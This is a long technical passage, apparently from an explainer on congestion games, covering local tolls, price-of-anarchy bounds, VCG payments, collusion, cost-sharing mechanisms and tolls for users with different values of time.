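An operator who knows which links each user can take could add half a minute to the charge on c. User 2 would then pay 3.5 on c and 3 on b, so they would move to b. User 1 would then pay 3 on b and would move to a. With the added charge, the optimum would be the only equilibrium.

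### How bad the worst case is

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* calculates the price of anarchy for latencies that are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. The table's last column gives the results of earlier tolls that use knowledge of the whole network.

| Highest power of x in the latency | No toll | Marginal-contribution charge | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Tolls using the whole network |
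|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

In every row, the marginal-contribution charge has a worse guarantee than no toll. The two-user network reaches the ratio of 3 for linear latencies, and a short proof shows that no network with linear latencies can exceed it.

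Take a link with latency ax, and suppose u users are on it in the equilibrium and v in the optimum. Each equilibrium user has a cost of a(2u − 1) on the link, and a user who joined would have a cost of a(2u + 1). No user can gain by switching alone to their optimal route, so summing over all users and links gives

Σ au(2u − 1) ≤ Σ av(2u + 1).

The equilibrium total is Σ au². Adding it to both sides and rearranging gives

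Σ au² ≤ Σ a(2uv + v − u² + u).

The expression in brackets is at most 3v². If d = u − v, then 3v² exceeds the expression by d(d − 1) + 2v(v − 1), and neither product can be negative when u and v are whole numbers. The equilibrium total is therefore at most Σ 3av², which is three times the optimal total. Adding a constant to a link's latency does not change the result.

### Finding the best local tolls

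To find the local toll with the lowest price of anarchy, *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* first reduces the problem to single powers of x. A road with latency 3x² + 2x behaves like three roads with latency x² and two with latency x, one after another. The operator therefore needs only one toll schedule for each power, and can add the schedules using the same coefficients as the latency.

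A linear program finds each schedule. Its unknowns are f(1), f(2) and so on, the sum of latency and toll when one user, two users or more are on the link, together with a number ρ. Suppose x users are on the link in both the equilibrium and the optimum, y only in the equilibrium, and z only in the optimum. The program makes ρ as large as possible while requiring, for every combination of x, y and z, that

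(x + z)ℓ(x + z) − ρ(x + y)ℓ(x + y) + yf(x + y) − zf(x + y + 1) ≥ 0.

Summed over all links, the first term is the optimal total and the second is ρ times the equilibrium total. The last two terms are the users' current costs minus the costs they would have if each switched alone to their optimal route. In an equilibrium this difference cannot be positive. The optimal total is therefore at least ρ times the equilibrium total, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ. The paper proves that this bound is exact, solves the program for 100 users, and shows how to extend a solution to any number of users.

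For latency x, the paper's formula gives the following costs.

| Users on the link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with no toll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost with the marginal-contribution charge | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Cost with the best local toll | 1 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.58 | 3.19 |

The best local toll is negative on a crowded link, so the operator pays people to use it. An operator who cannot pay users can multiply every link's cost (latency plus toll) by 2.012, including links with constant latency, and charge the difference between the new cost and the latency as the toll. This changes nobody's choice of route, because it scales every route's cost by the same factor.

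These tolls make users less reluctant to join a crowded link, the opposite of the marginal-contribution charge's effect. This removes the bad equilibrium in the two-user network, because the detour costs 3 and returning to the direct road costs only 1.50. But the tolls don't help in the ten-driver example. Even with all ten drivers on road B, its cost is about 6.1, well below the 10 minutes on A, so everyone takes B. Total travel time is 100, compared with 75 under the marginal-contribution charge. The toll with the best guarantee does worse here than the one with the worst guarantee. The paper lists as an open question how much minimizing the price of anarchy harms performance in less extreme cases.

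Fixed tolls are simpler and, for low powers, almost as good. For a latency of ax² + bx + c, a constant toll of 3a achieves the 5.33 in the table. The operator must know the coefficients of the latency functions to set any of these tolls, a requirement that motivates *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games* (2025).

### Why even full control has limits

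Paccagnan and Gairing proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total delay below the multiples of the optimum in the last column of the first table (2, 5, 15 and 52), even if the operator assigns every route. The proof concerns the general version of the problem, in which each user's options can be any sets of links and need not form a path. Tolls can match this limit, so in the worst case an operator with limited computing time can do as well by charging tolls as by assigning routes.

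The limit for a latency function ℓ is the largest value, over all whole numbers x, of

E[Pℓ(P)] / xℓ(x),

where P is a random number of users with average x. It follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each turn up independently with a small probability. For ℓ(x) = x, the average of P² is x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

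For a latency of ax + b, the limit is 1 + a/(a + b). A road that takes 10 minutes when empty and 0.01 minutes more for each car has a limit of about 1.001. Paccagnan and Gairing find that the limit is also close to 1 for the standard road formula with the coefficients from commonly used test networks. The large ratios in the table come from links where a single user greatly affects travel time.

### What happens as users multiply

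Meir and Parkes proved that, on a fixed network, every equilibrium under the marginal-contribution charge approaches the optimum as the number of users grows. This is consistent with the table, whose ratios hold for any number of users, because the two results let the number of users grow in different ways.

Suppose each user in the two-user network is replaced with a group of k smaller users, and each road takes x/k minutes when x users are on it. With k = 2, if everyone takes the detour, each user has a travel time of 3 and charges of 1.5, which add up to 4.5. A user who returned alone to the direct road would reduce that sum to 2.5, so this routing is no longer an equilibrium. The only suboptimal equilibrium left has one user from each group on the detour. For any k, its total travel time is 1 + 2/k² times the optimum. The ratio is 3 with one user in each group, 1.5 with two and 1.02 with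 ten.

The theorem of Meir and Parkes applies only when each user's effect on latency shrinks toward zero as the number of users grows. A thousand separate copies of the original two-user network have 2,000 users, but each user still doubles the travel time of a road by joining it, and the worst equilibrium is still three times the optimum. The theorem's proof bounds the effect of one extra user on any link by a small number ε. The finite-user calculation then differs from the small-user one by at most a constant times nε, where n is the number of users. Total travel time grows in proportion to n, so the relative error goes to zero as ε does.

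Their bounds also cover users who give the charge too much or too little weight. With linear latencies and enough users, total travel time exceeds the optimum by at most about 7 percent if everyone counts only half the charge, and by at most about 12.5 percent if everyone counts it double.

It is hard to say in general how many users the small-user model needs to be accurate. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) studied how well it approximates equilibria among many small players. According to Paccagnan and Gairing, the study's estimate of the approximation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, applies only if latencies always rise with traffic, and depends on the network. The model may therefore need a very large number of users.

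### How easily bad equilibria break down

In the two-user network, both users are indifferent between the detour and the direct road. If one user returns to the direct road, the second user's cost on the detour rises from 3 to 5, while the second user's own direct road is now empty and costs 1. The second user then returns as well, and the network reaches the optimum.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that this kind of indifference occurs in every worst case. If a network with local tolls has an equilibrium that reaches the price of anarchy for its class, every user in that equilibrium is indifferent between their current route and their optimal one. This holds for the marginal-contribution charge, the best local tolls and no toll.

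To study less extreme cases, Hill and colleagues use a stability margin, S. It is the extra cost users would face if each switched alone to their optimal route, summed over all users and divided by total travel time in the equilibrium. A larger margin means that users have a stronger preference for the routes they are on. For linear latencies and the marginal-contribution charge, the proof given above extends easily to this case. The users' extra costs add S times the equilibrium total to the left-hand side, so the ratio to the optimum is at most

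3/(1 + S).

In the triangle network with charges, two users would each pay 1 more if they took the direct route, and the other two would pay the same. The margin is 2/10 = 0.2, so the bound is 3/1.2 = 2.5, which equals the ratio of the bad equilibrium to the optimum. Users as a group can therefore strictly prefer a routing that takes 2.5 times as long as necessary.

Hill and colleagues use a linear program to compute such bounds for other latencies and tolls. For eight users and latencies up to the third power, the bound falls as the margin grows from 0 to 1 under all four policies they compare: no toll, the marginal-contribution charge, the best local toll and the best fixed local toll. They have not proved that these bounds are the lowest possible.

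They conclude that the worst equilibria are probably rare, since they require finely tuned latencies, and that users may escape them by choosing at random among equally good routes. The triangle supports the second point. The user from v to w is indifferent between routes. If that user goes directly, the user from u to w gains by doing the same, and the other two then follow. But this depends on the first user making a move that brings no immediate gain, which an operator could encourage by recommending the direct route.

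### Rewards for routers that learn

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer arrived at the same idea from machine learning. They wanted to reward routers that learn by trial and error where to send data, so that the whole network performs well. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines a router's "wonderful life utility" as the network's performance minus the performance it would have if the router's actions, and everything they affect, were set to zero while all else stayed the same. The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born. If performance is the negative of total travel time and the learner is a single user, this reward is the negative of the sum of that user's travel time and marginal-contribution charge.

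Any change that raises a router's own reward also raises the network's performance, or at least does not lower it. A simpler design that rewards every router with the performance of the whole network has the same property. Wolpert and Tumer prefer the difference reward because a shared reward requires sending every router the throughput of the entire network at each step. A shared reward also makes learning difficult, because one router's effect is hard to detect among the effects of all the others. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* describes the subtraction in the difference reward as removing much of the noise from other routers and leaving the signal of the router's own effect on the network.

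The ten-driver example shows how large the noise can be. Suppose one driver stays on road A while the other nine try out different roads. Total travel time varies between 75 and 100 minutes, but this driver's travel time plus charge is always 10 minutes. If the driver tries road B, the sum is 2x − 1, which depends only on x, the number of drivers on that road. A driver who learns from this sum can compare the two roads after far fewer trips than one who sees only the total travel time.

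*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to a problem outside routing, in which each agent chooses a night. It tests the difference reward against two more obvious rewards, one of which divides each night's reward equally among the agents who chose that night.

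## Getting truthful reports with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

An operator who asks users what their time is worth may get false answers if these lower the users' bills. VCG payments remove this incentive. The operator proceeds in four steps:

1. Every user reports a trip and a value of time.
2. The operator finds the routing with the lowest total cost, meaning the total value of the time users would spend traveling if their reports were true.
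3. The operator assigns each user a route from this routing.
4. Each user pays the others' total cost in this routing minus the others' total cost in the best routing without that user.

For the fourth step, the operator has to solve the routing problem again with each user left out in turn, so with ten users it may have to solve eleven problems in total. In *Socioeconomic Impact of Emerging Mobility Markets and Implementation Strategies*, Chremos and Malikopoulos (2020) propose a market of this kind for a city. Travelers request trips through a smartphone app and report details such as their value of time and the most they would pay. A central computer then recommends a service to each traveler, such as a train or a shared car.

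### Why honest reports are best

A user's cost, including the VCG payment, has three parts:

- the user's own true cost in the chosen routing,
- plus the others' reported cost in the chosen routing,
- minus the others' reported cost in the best routing without the user.

The third part depends only on the others' reports, so the user cannot change it. The user can affect the first two parts only by changing which routing the operator chooses, and the operator chooses the one with the lowest sum of reported costs. If the user is honest, that sum equals the total of the first two parts, so the operator already minimizes what the user wants to minimize. A false report can only leave that total the same or raise it.

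*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives this proof, which holds whatever the other users report, so the mechanism is truthful. The proof also covers false trips, because a user who reports the wrong destination gets a route to the wrong place, which has a high true cost.

The proof would work with any third part that does not depend on the user's own report, and Nisan and Ronen count all such rules as VCG mechanisms. Subtracting the cost the others would bear without the user also ensures that no payment is negative, because removing a user never slows down the rest. Nobody does worse by taking part than by staying at home, as long as the operator treats staying at home as a possible route. When everyone is honest, a user's cost including the payment equals the amount by which that user raises the lowest possible total. This increase cannot exceed the user's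 cost of staying at home, because the operator could always keep the user there and leave everyone else's route unchanged.

Some schemes that assign routes and bill users individually offer a weaker guarantee than VCG payments. In *Personalized Pareto-Improving Pricing-and-Routing Schemes for Near-Optimum Freight Routing* (2019), truck drivers know only how likely each level of demand is. An honest report gives them the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible routes and levels of demand. A driver who found out the actual demand might do better by lying, whereas with VCG payments lying would not help even then.

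### Three charges for the same road

In the ten-driver example, all drivers value time equally and the best routing has a total travel time of 75 minutes. Without one of the drivers, the best routing puts five on road B and four on road A, for a total of 25 + 40 = 65 minutes. A driver on B spends 5 minutes, so the other nine spend 70 in total, and the VCG payment is 70 − 65 = 5. A driver on A spends 10 minutes, so the others spend 65 in total and the payment is zero.

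The table compares this payment with the two earlier charges, and does the same for the six-traveler version of Braess's network.

| Charge in minutes | Driver on road B | Traveler in Braess's network |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost toll | 5 | 33 |
| Marginal-contribution charge | 4 | 22 |
| VCG payment | 5 | 22 |

On road B, the toll and the VCG payment are both 5 minutes, but for different reasons. The toll is a minute higher than the marginal-contribution charge because it includes the delay that drivers cause themselves. The VCG payment excludes that delay but accounts for what the operator would do if the driver were absent. With only four drivers on B, the operator would move someone there from A. That person would save 5 minutes and delay the four others by a minute each, for a net saving of 1 minute. The driver's presence delays the others on B by 4 minutes in total and prevents this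 1-minute saving, so the VCG payment is 5 minutes.

In Braess's network, the five remaining travelers would do best to stay on their routes, so the VCG payment equals the marginal-contribution charge. At the optimum, the VCG payment is never lower than that charge, because the operator can always keep everyone else on their current routes.

Because the operator assigns the routes, users cannot get stuck in a bad equilibrium of route choices. In the two-user network where both could end up on long detours, the operator puts both users on their direct routes. Neither delays the other, so neither pays.

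### An example with different values of time

Road 1 takes 10 minutes and has room for one user. Road 2 takes 20 minutes and has room for everyone. Three users value a minute at $3, $2 and $1.

The operator gives road 1 to the first user. The three trips cost $30, $40 and $20, for a total of $90. Without the first user, the second would take road 1, and the other two trips would cost $20 + $20 = $40 instead of $60. The first user therefore pays the difference, $20. The other two pay nothing, because the first user would have road 1 with or without them.

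If the second user reports $4 instead of $2, the operator gives them road 1. The others' trips now cost $60 + $20 = $80, compared with $30 + $20 = $50 if the second user were absent, so the payment is $30. The second user saves 10 minutes, worth $20 to them, but pays $30, so their cost rises from $40 to $50.

The first user can't gain by lying either. They would get road 1 for the same $20 with any report above $2, and a report below $2 would put them on the other road and raise their cost from $50 to $60. In effect, the three users are bidding $30, $20 and $10 for a saving of 10 minutes in the auction Vickrey described in 1961, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

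### Parallel roads, where the payments double as tolls

In this example, the operator could also post the $20 payment as a toll on road 1. The first user would still prefer road 1, at a cost of $50 instead of $60 on road 2. The second would be indifferent, at $40 on either road, and the third would stay on road 2.

*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works for any number of parallel roads. The proof assumes that each road has a fixed travel time as long as traffic stays within its capacity, that each capacity is a whole number of users, and that everyone has to travel.

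The best routing fills the fastest road with the users who value time most, then the next fastest, and so on. If a user leaves a road, the user with the highest value of time on the next road moves up. This frees a place for someone on the road after that, and so on down to the slowest road in use. Each user pays the total value of the moves their leaving would allow, where the value of a move is the time saved multiplied by the value of time of the user who moves up. Everyone on the same road would set off the same chain, so they all pay the same amount, as a toll requires.

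Suppose road 2 also has room for only one user, and a third road takes 25 minutes. If the user on road 1 left, the second user would save 10 minutes worth $2 each and the third would save 5 minutes worth $1 each, so the payment on road 1 is $25. The payment on road 2 is $5. The table shows what each user's trip would cost with these amounts as tolls.

| Value of a minute | Road 1 (10 minutes, $25 toll) | Road 2 (20 minutes, $5 toll) | Road 3 (25 minutes, no toll) |
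|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $55 | $65 | $75 |
| $2 | $45 | $45 | $50 |
| $1 | $35 | $25 | $25 |

Nobody can gain by leaving the assigned road, so the tolls support the optimum. They are also the lowest tolls that do so. The second and third users are each indifferent between their own road and the next faster one, so a lower toll would make one of them switch. An operator who only posts tolls could raise them by a few cents to break these ties.

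### A network where the payments fail as tolls

In a network of parallel roads, each road is a separate route. In other networks, routes can share links, and Jalota and colleagues use a small example to show that VCG payments may then fail as tolls. The numbers below are added for illustration.

Two users are making the same trip, which has three possible paths. Path 1 takes 10 minutes, path 2 takes 12 and path 3 takes 15. Path 1 shares its first link with path 3 and its last link with path 2, and each shared link has room for one user. If one user takes path 1, the other can't travel, so for both to travel, one has to take path 2 and the other path 3. If one user values a minute at $3 and the other at $1, the $3 user should take path 2, for a total cost of $36 + $15 = $51. The reverse would cost $45 + $12 = $57.

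Either user would take path 1 if alone. The high-value user adds 5 minutes to the other's trip, which the other values at $1 a minute, and so pays $5. The low-value user adds 2 minutes to the other's trip, which the other values at $3 a minute, and so pays $6.

If these payments were charged as tolls, the toll would be $5 on path 2 and $6 on path 3. The low-value user's total would then be $15 + $6 = $21 on path 3 and $12 + $5 = $17 on path 2, so the user would switch to path 2, no matter which links on the two paths carry the tolls. The proof in the paper swaps the two payments at one point, but the user would still switch with the swapped payments, because the totals would be $18 on path 2 and $20 on path 3.

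Other tolls do support the optimum. Jalota and colleagues use tolls that are zero on any link with spare capacity, so only the two shared links can have a toll. The toll on the first link of path 1 has to be at least $6, or the high-value user would switch to path 1 to save 2 minutes. The toll on the last link of path 1 has to be at least $3 more than the toll on the first, or the low-value user would switch to path 2 to save 3 minutes. The lowest tolls that work are therefore $9 for the user on path 2 and $6 for the user on path 3.

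But these tolls do not ensure truthful reports. If the high-value user reports $1.50 a minute, the two minimums fall to $3 and $6. The operator still assigns this user to path 2, and the bill drops from $9 to $6. A report just above $1 would lower it almost to $5, which is the VCG payment.

In this example, an operator who assigns the paths and bills each user individually for the VCG payment still gets honest reports. The example therefore does not establish Jalota and colleagues' conclusion that truthful reporting is generally impossible outside parallel networks. Tolls can also work here if the operator closes the middle link of path 1, which nobody uses in the optimum. Paths 2 and 3 then act like two parallel roads, and the VCG payments become $3 and zero. The high-value user prefers path 2, at $39 instead of $45, and the low-value user is indifferent at $15. However, a user who travels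 alone can no longer take the fastest path.

### Shortcuts in the calculation

The proof of truthfulness assumes that the operator finds the best routing, but this may take too long for large networks. If the operator instead uses a faster method that usually finds a good routing and applies the VCG formula to the result, users may gain by lying.

Suppose road 1 takes 10 minutes and has room for one user. Ann values a minute at $3 and can take road 1 or another road that takes 11 minutes. Ben values a minute at $2 and can take road 1 or a road that takes 20 minutes. The best routing gives road 1 to Ben, for a total cost of $33 + $20 = $53. But the operator uses a simple rule that gives the fastest road to whoever reports the highest value of time. Ann gets road 1, which raises Ben's cost from $20 to $40, so she pays $20 on top of her $30 delay cost, for a total of $50. If she reports $1 instead,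 Ben gets road 1. Ann then takes the 11-minute road and pays nothing, so her total cost is $33.

Ann's lie also makes the routing optimal. Nisan and Ronen point out that when an operator applies the VCG formula to an imperfect method, a user gains from lying only if the lie steers the operator to a routing with a lower total, counting the user's true cost and the others' reported costs. But users have to guess how the method will respond to everyone's reports, and their guesses can make the outcome worse. In one of Nisan and Ronen's examples, an auctioneer mistakenly sells to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice, Bob and Carol value the item at $2 million, $1.7 million and $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would then do better to bid less than Bob, Bob would respond by bidding even less, and Carol may end up with the item. No bidder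 has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

Nisan and Ronen also prove that the problem is very general. One of their theorems covers tasks such as finding the cheapest path through links with different owners, where each owner's cost depends only on that owner's own links. For these tasks, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments either always finds the optimum or sometimes produces results arbitrarily far from it. If the method picks a path that is not the cheapest, we can raise the cost of every link outside the cheapest path, one owner at a time. If this made the method switch to the cheapest path, some owner could have gained by falsely reporting the higher cost. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep choosing a path whose cost rises without limit, while the cost of the cheapest path stays the same. The theorem does not apply directly to congested roads, where each driver's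 cost depends on the routes of others, but the example of Ann and Ben shows that the same difficulty exists for drivers.

One solution is to limit the allowed routings in advance and find the exact best one. An operator could, for example, allow only three routes between each pair of points. Nisan and Ronen prove that VCG payments remain truthful if the list of allowed outcomes does not depend on the reports and the operator always picks the best outcome on the list. That outcome may be worse than the best possible routing, but users can't improve it by lying.

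Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism, which lets users suggest other inputs for the operator's method without changing their own reports. Ann could honestly report $3 and ask the operator to check what would happen if her value were $1. The operator would find the better routing and use it. A user who knows of a profitable lie can always submit it as a suggestion instead, although this does not make honesty best in every possible case.

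A third option is to change the payments. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham study a fast method for auctioning many items together that makes its choices one at a time and never revises them. The auction is not truthful with VCG payments, but they found another payment rule that makes it truthful for a restricted class of bidders.

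### Drivers who ignore their assigned route

Because VCG payments depend only on the reports, a driver assigned to road A in the ten-driver example would still gain by taking road B. So the operator has to enforce the assigned routes, or a mediator can recommend routes and combine the advice with tolls that are the same for everyone.

Enforcement matters less if a user's disobedience affects nobody else. *Coordinating charging request allocation between self-interested navigation service platforms* (2022) studies navigation companies that report where their drivers are and receive a set of charging stations for them. With VCG payments, a company has no reason to swap its drivers among its assigned stations, and honest reporting remains its best choice even if it can make such swaps. A swap leaves the other companies' costs unchanged, so one that helped the company would also lower the total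 cost, which the original assignment already minimizes. But a driver who takes road B against instructions delays the five drivers already there, and a bill based on reports does not include this delay.

### Users who coordinate their reports

Although no user can gain by lying alone, several users may gain by lying together.

In the example with one fast road, the first user pays $20 because the second would otherwise use that road and values the time saved at $20. If the second user reports $1 a minute instead of $2, the first pays only $10. The second user still spends 20 minutes on road 2 and pays nothing, so they lose nothing by lying, and the first user can share the $10 saving with them. If the second and third users both report zero, the first pays nothing. The routing remains optimal in both cases, so the operator bears the loss.

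Collusion can also change who receives a service. In *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, Moulin and Shenker (1996) give an example where users share the cost of access to a network. Connecting one user costs $3, connecting two costs $5, and connecting three costs $6. The first user would pay up to $4 for access and the other two up to $1.20 each. The best choice is to connect only the first user, who pays $3. But if the other two both claim that access is worth $4 to them, the operator connects all three and charges each of them $1. All three users gain, while the operator collects $3 and spends $6.

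This lie requires coordination, because a user who lied alone would pay $1.80 for access worth $1.20. In another of Moulin and Shenker's examples, a user can lower someone else's payment by lying alone, and loses nothing by doing so. Connecting either of two users alone costs $6, and connecting both costs $8. Each values access at $5, so the operator connects both and charges them $3 each. If one of them reports $7 instead, that user still pays $3, but the other's payment falls to $2.

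### Surplus from congestion and deficit from shared access

The operator loses money in the access example even if everyone is honest. Suppose all three users really value access at $4. The net benefit of connecting everyone is $12 − $6 = $6. If any one user were left out, it would be $8 − $5 = $3, so each user adds $3. What Moulin and Shenker call the marginal contribution mechanism lets each user keep the net benefit they add, so each pays $4 − $3 = $1. The operator again collects $3 and spends $6.

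The deficit arises because each additional user costs less to connect than the one before. The first costs $3, the second $2 and the third $1, but each user pays only $1, the cost of adding the last. Moulin and Shenker study cost functions with this property, which are called submodular. With these functions, the mechanism either breaks even or runs a deficit.

On a congested road, each additional user adds more to the total travel time than the one before. In the ten-driver example, the lowest possible total is 1 minute for one driver, 4 for two and 9 for three. The fifth driver adds 9 minutes, and each later driver adds 10. With VCG payments, each driver's travel time and payment add up to 10 minutes, the amount the last driver adds to the total. For all ten drivers, that comes to 100 minutes, of which 75 are travel time and 25 are payments that the operator collects as a surplus. It is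 difficult to return this money without giving users a new reason to lie.

Moulin and Shenker discuss congestion only briefly and say that their mechanism could run a surplus or a deficit when there is congestion. In the routing problem, the operator cannot run a deficit if it has no costs of its own to cover, because users bear the congestion as lost time and no VCG payment is negative.

For shared access, the deficit can be as large as the whole cost. If a broadcast costs the same however many people receive it, and enough people want it, an additional user adds no cost, so nobody pays. An operator who has to cover costs might prefer to give up always serving the best set of users. Moulin and Shenker cite a 1976 proof by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont that no truthful cost-sharing mechanism can always serve the best set of users and cover its costs exactly. They prove that the marginal contribution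 mechanism is essentially the only truthful one that always serves the best set, never pays users, and never leaves an honest user worse off than without service. *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (2001), the later version of their paper, calls this mechanism marginal cost pricing.

The main alternative divides the cost by a fixed formula, such as an equal split, among the users who accept their share. Suppose a broadcast costs $6 and three users value it at $5.90, $2.90 and $1.90. A three-way split is $2 each, so the third user declines. The second then declines to pay $3, and the first declines to pay $6. Nobody gets the broadcast, although it is worth $10.70 to the three users together. The marginal contribution mechanism would serve all three but collect only $1.20 of the $6 cost.

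Moulin and Shenker still favor such formulas for access costs, because the formulas cover the cost exactly and groups of users cannot gain by lying together. They single out the Shapley value, which charges each user the cost they add, averaged over every order in which the users could join. It has the smallest worst-case loss of any formula in the class they study. But the case for these formulas is weaker when each additional user costs more than the last. The only mechanisms that then cover costs exactly and prevent groups from gaining by lying essentially put the users in a fixed order and charge each for the cost they add. Two users with the same effect on the network would pay different amounts because of their places in the order.

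### Auctions that pay the owners of links

VCG payments are also used in a different routing problem, in which the owners of a network have private information and the operator pays them to carry traffic. Each owner has a fixed cost per unit of traffic, so congestion is not a factor.

In *A BGP-based mechanism for lowest-cost routing*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2005) apply this idea to the separately run networks that make up the Internet. Each network reports its cost of carrying a packet, and packets take the cheapest path. A network on that path is paid its reported cost plus the extra cost of the cheapest path that avoids it. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that this is the only truthful rule that always uses the cheapest paths and pays nothing to networks that carry no traffic. The rule requires a path around every network, because a network that packets couldn't avoid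 could demand any price.

The payments can be much higher than the costs. In one of their examples, the cheapest path goes through two networks with costs of 2 and 1, and the best alternative costs 5. The first network receives 2 + (5 − 3) = 4 and the second receives 1 + (5 − 3) = 3, a total of 7 for a path that costs 3. In another, a network with a cost of 1 receives 9, because the only way around it costs 9.

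Long paths make this worse, because every owner on the path receives a bonus for the same saving. In *On the Expected VCG Overpayment in Large Networks*, Karger and Nikolova describe two parallel paths of n and 2n links, where every link costs 1. Each link on the shorter path receives a bonus of n. With ten links, the operator pays 110 for a path that costs 10. They also cite a proof by Elkind and colleagues that every truthful mechanism for buying paths can overpay by an arbitrarily large factor, so switching to another truthful payment rule does not solve the problem.

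Typical networks may have much lower overpayments. Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated the payments for a map of 5,773 Internet networks, assuming each had a cost of 1 and traffic was equal between all pairs. The average payment was 1.44 and the highest was 9. They suggest that high payments would not last, since such payments would encourage other networks to build competing links. Real costs differ between networks, so the actual figures could be higher or lower.

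Karger and Nikolova found that adding links does not always reduce overpayment. They studied random networks in which each pair of points has a direct link with probability p and every link costs 1. Once such a network is dense enough, the average overpayment is p/(2 − p) of the cost, which is a third when p is one half and rises as p increases. Two points without a direct link usually have several two-link paths between them, so no owner receives a bonus. The owner of a direct link receives a bonus of 1, because the next best path has two links. A denser network has more direct links, so more owners receive the bonus.

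## Handling users who value time and trips differently

When users value time differently, an operator who posts tolls instead of billing users individually must choose between minimizing total travel time and minimizing the total value users place on that time, because the two goals lead to different tolls.

### Weighting delay by the value of time

Suppose the operator wants to minimize the total value of time spent. One more user on a link with traffic f delays everyone there by ℓ′(f). The cost of this delay is ℓ′(f) times the sum of their values of time, so the toll in money is

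f × ℓ′(f) × (average value of time of the users on the link).

This amount is the same whoever causes the delay, so a single posted price is enough. The toll supports the optimum for the same reason as when all users value time equally.

In the ten-driver example, again treated as a flow, suppose two drivers value a minute at $3 and the other eight at $1. The total cost of travel time is lowest when both $3 drivers and one $1 driver take road B. Their average value of time is $7/3, so the toll is 3 × 1 × 7/3 = $7. Road B then costs a $1 driver $3 + $7 = $10, the same as road A, and costs a $3 driver $16, compared with $30 on A. The time spent is worth $21 on B and $70 on A, or $91 in total. An even split would take less total time (75 minutes instead of 79) but cost at least $95.

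When drivers value time differently, a routing can satisfy the marginal-cost condition without being the best one. Suppose twelve drivers can choose between two identical roads, each of which takes x minutes with x drivers on it. Six drivers value a minute at $3 and six at $1. If each road has three drivers of each type, both roads take 6 minutes and have a toll of $12, so nobody has a reason to switch. The drivers' time is worth $144 in total. If five of the $3 drivers had one road to themselves, it would take 5 minutes and the other road 7, and the total would fall to $75 + $63 = $138. Tolls of $15 and $9 would sustain this arrangement, but an operator who only adjusts tolls to current traffic may never find it.

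### Keeping plain travel time as the target

If an operator prefers to count everyone's minutes equally, the marginal-cost principle no longer gives a single toll. Each user would have to pay the value of fℓ′(f) minutes of their own time, which differs from user to user. With five drivers on road B, a driver who values a minute at $3 would owe $15, and one who values it at $1 would owe $5. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, point out that this requires the operator to know each user's type whenever they enter a link.

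A single $5 toll on road B is enough. The $1 drivers are then indifferent between the roads, the $3 drivers prefer B, and five drivers in total can use B without anyone wanting to switch. The toll depends on the indifferent drivers' value of time, not on the average.

Cole and colleagues proved that in every network with one origin and one destination, one set of tolls can steer all users correctly, however much they differ in their value of time. This is not obvious in a larger network, where the toll on one link affects users who are comparing many different routes. The proof relies only on the usual assumptions about latency functions.

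The theorem requires every user to care at least a little about money. If six of the ten drivers ignored tolls, all six would take road B, and no toll could reduce its traffic to five.

### The fixed-point proof

The proof starts with networks in which the optimum uses every link, no route can loop back on itself, latencies strictly increase with traffic, and there are finitely many types of user. A given set of tolls then produces exactly one level of traffic on each link. Cole and colleagues define a rule for adjusting the toll on each link:

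new toll = old toll + (current traffic ÷ optimal traffic) − 1.

If the result is negative, the new toll is zero, and if it is above some high ceiling T, the new toll is T. For example, all ten drivers take road B when it has no toll, which is twice the optimal number, so the rule raises the toll by 1. Once B has five drivers, the rule no longer changes its toll.

The rule turns any set of tolls between 0 and T into another such set, and a small change in the old tolls causes only a small change in the new ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule therefore has at least one fixed point, which is a set of tolls that it does not change. At a fixed point, each link has the optimal traffic, too much traffic despite a toll of T, or too little traffic despite having no toll.

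We still have to show that every link has the optimal traffic if T is large enough. Suppose a link from v to w has too much traffic even though its toll is T. We can order the network's points so that all traffic moves forward, and draw a dividing line anywhere between v and w. All the traffic crosses this line exactly once, and in the optimum at least as much traffic crosses it. Since the link from v to w carries too much traffic, some other link across the line must carry too little, and that link has no toll.

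Moving the line gives a series of free links that span the stretch from v to w. When T is very large, differences in travel time hardly matter compared with tolls, so everyone takes a route with nearly the lowest toll. Cole and colleagues use this to show that the lowest toll for reaching w is at most 2T/3 more than the lowest toll for reaching v. But some users pay T to go directly from v to w, which makes sense for them only if the lowest toll for w exceeds that for v by at least 11T/12. This contradicts the 2T/3 limit, so every link has the optimal traffic.

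The remaining steps extend the result to other networks, latencies and populations, mostly by approximation. If latencies strictly increase with traffic and there are finitely many user types, every equilibrium under the tolls has the same traffic on each link, so there is no worse equilibrium. Cole and colleagues suspected that the same holds for a continuous range of types, but could not prove it.

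### Calculating the tolls

The fixed-point argument gives no efficient way to find the tolls. Cole and colleagues show that an operator can find them by linear programming when there are finitely many types of user and the latency functions are convex.

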